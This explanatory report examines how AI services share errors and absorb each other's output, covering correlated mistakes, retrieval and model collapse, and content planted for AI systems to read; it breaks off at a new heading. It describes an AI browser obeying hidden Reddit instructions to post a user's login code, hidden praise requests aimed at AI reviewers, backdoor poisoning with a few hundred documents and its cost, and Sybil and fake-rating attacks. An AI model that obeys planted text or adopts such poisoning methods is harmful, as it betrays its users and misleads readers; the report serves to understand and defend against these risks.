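### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first set, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

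In the larger set, sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement beyond what guessing would produce therefore remains when models share neither. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A customer can't always tell how independent two products are. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

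Some of this agreement may reflect bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others, but some of the agreement arose from flaws in the test. Some wrong answers are also closer to the truth than others, so good models may converge on them. That would explain the overlap but wouldn't make relying on several models any safer.

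The overlap weakens the common safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. If 15 models were each right three times in four and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

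The same problem affects models that check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. The bias was strongest towards models from the same family. A monitor from another family, which Anderson recommends, should therefore catch more errors than a copy of the monitored model would, but fewer than an independent checker.

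Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When 20 different language models ranked the applicants, about 20 per cent had none. Some of those people were presumably poor fits for the job, so the figure overstates wrongful exclusions.

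### When similarity helps

Agents running on the same model can make the same choice even when almost any choice would do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a *branch* (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

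Behaving alike helps when agents need to make the same choice, such as settling on a file format or a rule about who gives way, and does harm when they need to make different ones, such as when dividing up work. Suppose two agents each have to pick one of ten meeting places without communicating. If they choose at random, they meet one time in ten, and if they think alike, they nearly always meet. But if the ten places are servers and the agents need to spread their work, agents that think alike nearly always collide, while random choice keeps them apart nine times in ten.

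Even in hiring, similarity has some benefits. In simulations where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received several offers, chose one and left the rest to others. Applying to many firms also made less difference. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of several companies. Those models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random, but in this market their greater accuracy outweighed the overlap.

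Anthropic expects agents from different companies to vary more than its own did, because they will have different instructions, histories and models. The simplest remedy for unwanted similarity is randomness. For example, an agent that puts a random number in its branch name will rarely choose the same name as another agent, even if both run on the same model. Randomness helps much less with shared errors of judgement, since an employer can't correct a flaw in how it judges applicants by rejecting them at random.

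## Services that read each other's output

Services can also come to share an error when one publishes it and another reads it. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. If another AI service wrote one of those pages, any mistake in it reaches the chatbot as evidence.

### A joke about Google Bard

In March 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Google has a reputation for closing its own services, so a user named Juan Buis asked Bard how soon Google would shut it down. Bard replied that Google had already done so on 21 March, after less than six months, because too few people were using it. According to Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake*, Bard took this from a joking comment that Google would close Bard in a year, posted on Hacker News, a discussion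 site popular with programmers.

Buis posted the answer on Twitter, and Windows Central wrote its article about the mistake. By the morning of 22 March, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was telling users that Bard had been shut down and citing that article as its source.

The claim looked more reliable at each step. Readers on Hacker News could see that the comment was a joke, but Bard repeated it as fact, with a date and a reason. The article quoted Bard to correct it, and Bing repeated the quotation without the correction. The writer later explained in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat* (2023) that Bing's citation didn't show the headline. A user who didn't click the link would have thought that a news site had confirmed the closure.

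The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) adds that someone had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure, apparently as part of the joke. None of these accounts suggests that anyone was trying to deceive Bard or Bing.

Each chatbot misread a page, and its developers could have found that weakness by testing it alone on jokes and corrections. But Bing could make this mistake only because Bard had made one first and people had written about it. The mistake did little damage. After about a day Bing declined to comment on the subject, and later it answered correctly, citing the same article.

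### Melted eggs

Later in 2023, Google's search engine showed users an AI-generated answer claiming that eggs can be melted. The answer came from the question-and-answer site Quora, which had begun to put AI-generated answers at the top of its pages, and Google displayed it as its own top result. According to We Got This Covered's *Can You Melt Eggs?*, a person had given a correct answer just below it on Quora. The news site Ars Technica repeated the search and got the same result, "Yes, an egg can be melted". Google then indexed the Ars Technica article, and its top result changed to say that eggs cannot be melted.

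News coverage therefore corrected the error about eggs but spread the one about Bard. Both articles were accurate, and the outcome depended on which sentence the next service took from each.

### Why five sources can count as one

People often check a claim by looking for several sources that agree, and a chatbot can do the same. This works only if the sources are independent. Suppose "yes" and "no" seem equally likely before anyone looks, and each website is right four times in five. If one site says yes, the chance that yes is correct is 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. If five independent sites all say yes, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, or a chance of 99.9 per cent.

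If four of those sites copied the fifth, the chance is still 80 per cent. Even a suspicion of copying removes most of the benefit of agreement. If there was a 50 per cent chance beforehand that the four would copy the fifth, agreement among all five raises the figure only to 85 per cent.

A chatbot usually can't detect which sources copied others. Twenty websites might base articles on the same chatbot answer without linking to it or to each other, and each might word the claim differently.

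### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

The same problem now affects reference works. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and edits. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) of the web analytics company Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI services, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million, or 70 times as many, but Law estimates that it gets about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to those visits, AI services cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

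Some Grokipedia articles carry a Creative Commons licence, which permits copying. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that these articles are on average 90 per cent similar to the matching Wikipedia articles. A chatbot that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source.

Grokipedia can add errors of its own where it departs from Wikipedia. Its original entry on Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The team had not done this, as DiResta explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details.

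Slant can also spread between services, and it is harder to check than a number. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 US politicians. Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of the most conservative read as further right.

An encyclopedia can also go out of date without any sign on the page. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia stopped changing its articles around 24 April 2026 without announcing it. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no change in any of their text. By August, 13,002 suggested edits were waiting for a decision, and the article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company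 had gone public in June. Updates have since resumed, according to Монахова's Russian news report, *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

### Chatbots that retrieve their own answers

Retrieval can also make answers more alike without adding anything false. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when people publish articles based on a chatbot's answers and the chatbot later retrieves them. They gave a model a set of web pages and had it answer the same question ten times. They then had it expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with that article, and asked the question again.

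One question was who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. At first, some names came up in all ten answers and others in only two or three. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was now in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers remained.

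A question counted as collapsed when all ten answers listed the same items or, for questions that don't ask for a list, when all the compared answers paraphrased each other. Across several versions of the experiment, 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In one version, replacing a single page raised the share of collapsed list questions from 3 to 23 per cent. Collapse didn't occur in control runs without self-written articles.

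The model cited its own articles 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for the AI-written pages among the originals and 7.4 per cent for the human-written ones. Its articles also answered the question more directly. But when Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

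This preference may not extend to services from different companies. AI-written pages in general had little advantage, and Druck and Smith didn't test whether one model prefers another's articles. They added no new human-written pages during the simulations and don't claim to have shown that the collapse is already happening. But in June 2026, an AI detector classed 42.7 per cent of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions as wholly or partly AI-written, up from 38.9 per cent in January.

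An operator who tracks only accuracy might not notice AI-written articles replacing original pages in the top search results. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. A language model then combined each question's pages into 20 new articles, which were written to rank well in search but contained no new evidence. These articles made up two thirds of the documents but about 80 per cent of the top ten search results. The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68 and 71 per cent throughout, partly because the new articles were correct more often than the original pages.

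### Model collapse

Services also read each other's output through training, which is a slower process. Developers train new models on text from the web, some of which now comes from older models. *Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can follow when successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data.

Druck and Smith illustrate the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die that matches those ten results. The new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way. Such losses are common in small samples, since ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face 73 per cent of the time.

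The same thing happens gradually with a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes quantities such as adult height. Take *n* samples from the curve, calculate their mean and variance (a measure of spread), and use these two numbers to draw a new curve. Then take *n* samples from the new curve and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood method measures spread around the sample's own mean, which always lies at least as close to the samples as the true mean does. It therefore underestimates the variance slightly, and on average each round multiplies the variance by

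1 − 1/*n*

With *n* = 100, the factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent, of the original. Most runs end with less than that, because a few runs with a large spread pull up the average. The median run ends with about 13 per cent.

A common correction divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which removes the underestimate. The variance then stays at 100 per cent on average, but still falls to about 36 per cent in the median run. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each round starts from the previous round's slightly wrong mean.

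Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, when they showed that language models trained repeatedly on their own output became less diverse and eventually produced text that no longer resembled the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in reply that year that models do not collapse if developers add the synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it.

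The table shows how much difference this makes to a bell curve's expected variance after 100 rounds, each of which adds or replaces 100 samples.

| What each new curve is based on | Variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last curve | 37% |
| 99 samples from the last curve and 1 new real one | 68% |
| 90 samples from the last curve and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| Every sample so far, including the original 100 | 98% |

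In the last row, the original samples make up only 1 per cent of the data by the hundredth round. Yet little variance is lost, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data than the last, so its errors hardly move the curve. If the process went on forever, about 98 per cent of the variance would remain.

Later work mostly supports the view that model collapse depends on conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) describes earlier findings that adding synthetic data carelessly can cause collapse, while selecting it carefully can reduce the risk or even improve a model. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues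 that predictions of severe collapse depend on strong assumptions, and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

### How much of the web do AI services write?

Whether those assumptions hold depends partly on how much AI-written text is online. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from a public web archive for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

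Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. This is probably because Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for text the detectors missed or wrongly flagged. New pages contain far more AI text than old ones. Pew found signs of it in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Graphite, a search marketing firm that employs Druck and Smith, estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI writes about half of newly published articles, a share that has changed little since early 2025.

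These studies measure the web, not the models trained on it, so they don't show that collapse has begun. If a quarter of each batch in the bell-curve example were synthetic and the rest were new real data, the variance would settle at about 99 per cent of its original value. The web is also closer to the last row of the table than to the first, because old pages mostly stay online while new ones appear, and developers can keep earlier copies.

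Rare information is more at risk than this suggests. A training set may contain billions of sentences but only a few about a particular village, so the relevant *n* is small. If a batch of new text would contain three mentions of the village on average, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it contains none. A developer who keeps the old data still has the earlier mentions, but a model can't learn from them what has happened in the village since.

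AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 11.6 per cent of pages on the most heavily linked sites, such as those of large institutions, and on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least linked sites, which include those of small businesses and local organisations. A developer could reduce the share of AI text by favouring well-linked sites, but would lose some of the pages most likely to mention the village.

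## People who plant content for AI services to read

A subject that few people write about, like the village, is also easy to lie about. If the web has only three sentences about it, one person can write more false ones than that in an afternoon. Those sentences can reach every AI service that reads from the same site or search index, even if the person has no access to any of the services.

Planted text can reach an AI service through its training data, a search index, or a page or file that the service opens during a task, such as an email or a CV. Adding chosen material to training data, known as *data poisoning*, is the slowest route. It may be months before a developer trains a model on the material, but the effect can then last until the developer trains a new one. Text in a search index can change answers within a day, and stops doing so once the index drops the page. Text in a page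 or file affects only the services that open it, but the planter can tailor it to the task.

People who plant content also differ in what they write. Some write false claims. Others fake signals of quality, such as reviews, rankings and links, which services use to select which claims to repeat. Others write instructions, often in a form people can't see, and hope that a service will follow them. This method is called *indirect prompt injection*.

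### False evidence and missing evidence

In the basic version of Manheim's input spoofing model, the opponent can't change the victim's goal or learning method, but can cause events that appear in the public data the victim learns from. The victim then draws reasonable conclusions from false evidence.

In a second version, the victim chooses which data to collect next, and the opponent creates a source that looks especially useful. For example, a chatbot that searches the web chooses the pages that seem to answer the question best.

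In a third version, the opponent hides true data instead of adding false data. Suppose 20 guests would review a hotel honestly, ten giving it five stars and ten giving it one, for an average of 3. If the owner persuades eight of the unhappy guests not to post their reviews, the average rises to 4.33. The owner would have to add 40 fake five-star reviews to get the same average. Hiding reviews is also harder to detect, because every review on the site is real.

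People can spoof pricing programs too. Manheim points to comments under Eisen's post about the fly book that suggested buyers could get discounts from programs that base their prices on other listings. If a program always charges 0.9983 times the lowest rival price, a buyer could list a copy of a $40 book at $5, then buy the program's copy for $4.99.

### A contest that never took place

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how much work it takes to get AI services to repeat a false claim, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. He published an article on his own low-traffic website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. The list also included real reporters who had given permission and some fictional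 ones. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were presenting the ranking as fact.

The website published what its owner wrote, the search index listed a page whose title closely matched the question, and the chatbot summarised that page. There was no better page to find. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, which made the topic easy to dominate. Testing the chatbot on honest pages would not have revealed the problem, nor would testing the index for relevance.

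It was still partly a single-system failure, because each developer could have tested its own chatbot on planted pages. Search specialists told Germain that tricks this simple no longer worked on ordinary search engines. Readers of those search results could also have seen that the champion had announced the title on his own website.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his contest by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. As with the supposed closure of Bard, a correction had reinforced the error. Her failure also suggests that planting content gets harder once even a few pages cover a subject, because a new page has to outweigh them.

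Companies have more to gain from planting content than journalists do. Germain cites a study of ChatGPT's answers when people asked it for the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers that relied on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

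The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material from state media, officials and influencers in dozens of languages. It started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Very few people read them. One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the network was publishing for AI services to read.

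NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways. One prompt was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was designed to produce misinformation, in some cases by getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media platform, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, although he had not banned it.

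Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures a few weeks later. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited the network, mostly without endorsing it.

They also criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full prompts or coding rules, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Its scoring rules do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a warning to be cautious. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to produce misinformation, so the 33 per cent is a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

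Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. The network appeared in 14 of 160 answers to prompts borrowed from NewsGuard and 20 of 160 answers to prompts that closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites. It appeared in none of 96 answers about well-known claims that the press had debunked.

But data voids and planting can both be part of the explanation. Anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids, even without trying to. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this network copies everything. That is evidence about what the operators intended, but their intent doesn't change what a chatbot does when it finds only their article. The results do count against the stronger claim that the network has changed how chatbots describe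 the war in general.

Data voids can also fill with reliable sources. In an informal test published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social claim and linked to fact-checks.

Later studies still disagree widely, largely because they use different questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about data voids, such as whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. When they repeated the claim, Claude also flagged or contradicted it 60 per cent of the time, and Mistral 20 per cent. Over all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent and Mistral in about 34 per cent. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged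 from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

At the other extreme, Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, tested five models with 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They used software to generate the questions from Russian propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary news questions. When the models gave the Russian government's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

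Both results can be right. Someone who asks about the war in general will seldom get a planted claim, but someone who asks about a village covered by only one side often will. The larger study is the better guide to everyday use, though people who plant content can choose subjects that few others write about.

Many answers also cite such sources without endorsing them. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that four chatbots, asked about the invasion in five languages, cited sources attributed to the Russian state in almost a fifth of their answers. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers to see how they treated claims from a single Russian propaganda organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 per cent used them without mentioning where they came from.

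Blocking known sites may not keep their false claims out of AI answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. One reason to expect little change is that, according to NewsGuard, the network copies its claims from other sites that remain available.

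### From web page to training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language pages from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release.

A model doesn't necessarily learn the text in Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site that was part of another Russian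 operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Text from a set of websites linked to Chinese public relations firms was mostly missing from the archive, because it loads only after a browser runs a program on the page, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's articles existed, so the test can't show whether newer models have learned them. A model that can recite an article may still reject its claims when asked about them. DFRLab's prediction that the network will almost certainly skew future models therefore goes further than its evidence.

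A planter may need few documents to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of a normal text, the trigger and random gibberish.

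With 100 poisoned documents the backdoor didn't work reliably, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

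One likely reason is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them teaches the model nothing else about it. This would not apply to a false claim about a well-reported war, because every accurate article is evidence against the claim. The finding is therefore weak evidence that 250 propaganda articles could change what a model reports about Ukraine. It is more worrying for triggers and obscure subjects.

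The number may not be constant outside the tested range either. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. But a planter is much less likely to reach fine-tuning data through the open web. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

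Getting 250 documents into a training set is harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 archived pages. When they inserted simulated comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Only 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters for language, quality and other features. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

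0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. At that rate, a planter would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. A planter who went only to pages with comment sections would need far fewer, about 6,300 by the same figures. Both numbers assume that moderators and spam filters leave the comments up, which Graf and colleagues did not test because they avoided posting on live sites.

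Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false or slanted claims. Rewriting might therefore remove the gibberish backdoor, but it would often preserve an ordinary-looking opinion.

To test whether such opinions have any effect, Graf and colleagues trained small models on data containing planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to favour the company the planted text preferred, but much of the effect disappeared after *instruction tuning*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Even the lowest dose of planted text was a share of the training data about six times that of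 the 250 documents for the largest model in that earlier result, so these experiments don't show that a few hundred comments would sway a commercial chatbot.

### Hidden text in research papers

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 *preprints* (research papers made public before formal publication) by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny type, asked AI systems for favourable reviews. Human readers see blank space, but software that extracts the text includes every character, whatever its colour or size.

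Journals and conferences rely on researchers to review papers, and some reviewers have a chatbot do it even where the rules forbid it. An author at Waseda University defended the hidden text as a way to catch these reviewers. That defence would be more convincing if the text had asked for something harmless that an editor could look for, such as an unusual word. A request for praise benefits the author whenever nobody notices it. The discovery shows that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not how often they succeeded.

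No program malfunctioned here either. The preprint site accepted a valid file, the viewer displayed white text on a white page, and the extraction software copied that text along with the rest. Testing any of these programs alone would not reveal a problem, because the trick depends on the software extracting text that a person reading the page can't see.

### Why language models obey the wrong text

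Most software keeps commands and data apart. A spreadsheet doesn't delete a file because someone types "delete this file" into a cell. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the contents of a web page as one long sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models not to follow instructions in text from outside sources. But this training only makes models less likely to follow them, and nothing in the model strictly enforces the boundary.

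It can also be hard to define which instructions on a web page an agent should follow. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation steps on the program's web page. If the page also contains a step that sends the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent has to recognize that this step doesn't serve the user. Ignoring all instructions on web pages would make the agent safer but much less useful.

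In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated this kind of attack on Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. They put hidden instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found a one-time login code in the user's email, and posted it in a reply on Reddit. The attack worked because Comet could both read a stranger's text and act with the user's access. Reddit and the email service worked as intended, since Reddit displayed a comment and the email service showed a message to its logged-in owner.

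Models have become much better at resisting such attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different set of browser tests. Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, about 10,000 of every million attacks of the tested kind would succeed.

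Low attack success rates in a fixed test can also be misleading, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models, adapting their attacks to each defence. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

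### One liar among four informants

A model that ignores every planted instruction can still accept planted facts. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could work out which source to distrust. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

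Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies. One trusted every report, and the other ignored a scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. In the route-choosing task, as the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. The weaker models had the same evidence of lying but used it less.

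An agent can be too suspicious, because a lone source is sometimes right. In a second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. All four knew facts that favoured the worse option, but the facts that favoured the better one were split among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

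Anthropic points out that simply making agents more sceptical would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. A chatbot faces the same problem on the web, where the one page that contradicts all the others may be made up or may be the only honest report from a village.

The rule for exposing a liar also works only if the honest scouts outnumber the dishonest ones. If one person controlled three of the four scouts and had them all tell the same lie, the rule would exclude the honest one.

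## People who pose as many participants or as AI agents

Someone who controls three of the four scouts has carried out a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many independent participants. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personality disorder. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur analysed the problem for networks of computers that store one another's files. A user of such a network might keep copies of a file on three other computers in case one fails or cheats. If all three belong to the same person, that person can delete every copy.

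The user sees only *identities*, such as account names or cryptographic keys. With keys, the user can verify that two messages come from the same holder, but not that two keys have different holders.

If no trusted authority issues identities, a network can still require each newcomer to prove that it has resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Douceur proved that an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest permitted member can solve 50 puzzles and pass for 50 members. He also proved that if the network doesn't test everyone at once, an attacker with a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities.

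Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs only ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak attacker can gain many identities if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 members, it could satisfy ten members under one name, the next ten under another, and so on until it had 100 identities.

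A trusted issuer, such as a passport office, can prevent one person from posing as many by giving each person only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each person gets only one, and that in practice this takes manual or in-person checks, which can be slow and costly. Any scheme for giving AI agents identities faces the same difficulty.

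### What 200 fake ratings cost

Suppose 100 customers have honestly rated a shop, with an average of 2 stars. Their ratings add up to 200 stars. If the owner adds 200 fake five-star ratings, the total is 1,200 stars from 300 ratings, an average of 4. In general, raising the average of *n* honest ratings from *m* to a target *t* takes

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(5 − *t*)

fake five-star ratings. An average of 3 would take only 50 of them, while 4.5 would take 500. Using the median instead of the average would make things worse in this case, because two thirds of the ratings are fake and the median would be 5.

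Whether this pays depends largely on the price of each fake account. Many sites require each new account to confirm a phone number by text message, and some companies sell these confirmations. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that in the year to July 2025, a confirmation cost an average of $0.10 with a British number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. They attribute high prices such as Japan's to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Confirming 200 accounts would therefore cost $20, $52 or $986. If the shop makes $10 on each extra sale, it would recover the cost of the British accounts after two extra sales and the Japanese ones after 99.

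If a site accepts phone numbers from any country, attackers can register fake accounts with numbers from the country where they cost least. If the site accepts ratings only from buyers, posting 200 fake ratings also means paying for 200 purchases, but a shop that buys from itself gets most of that money back.

### A forum for AI agents

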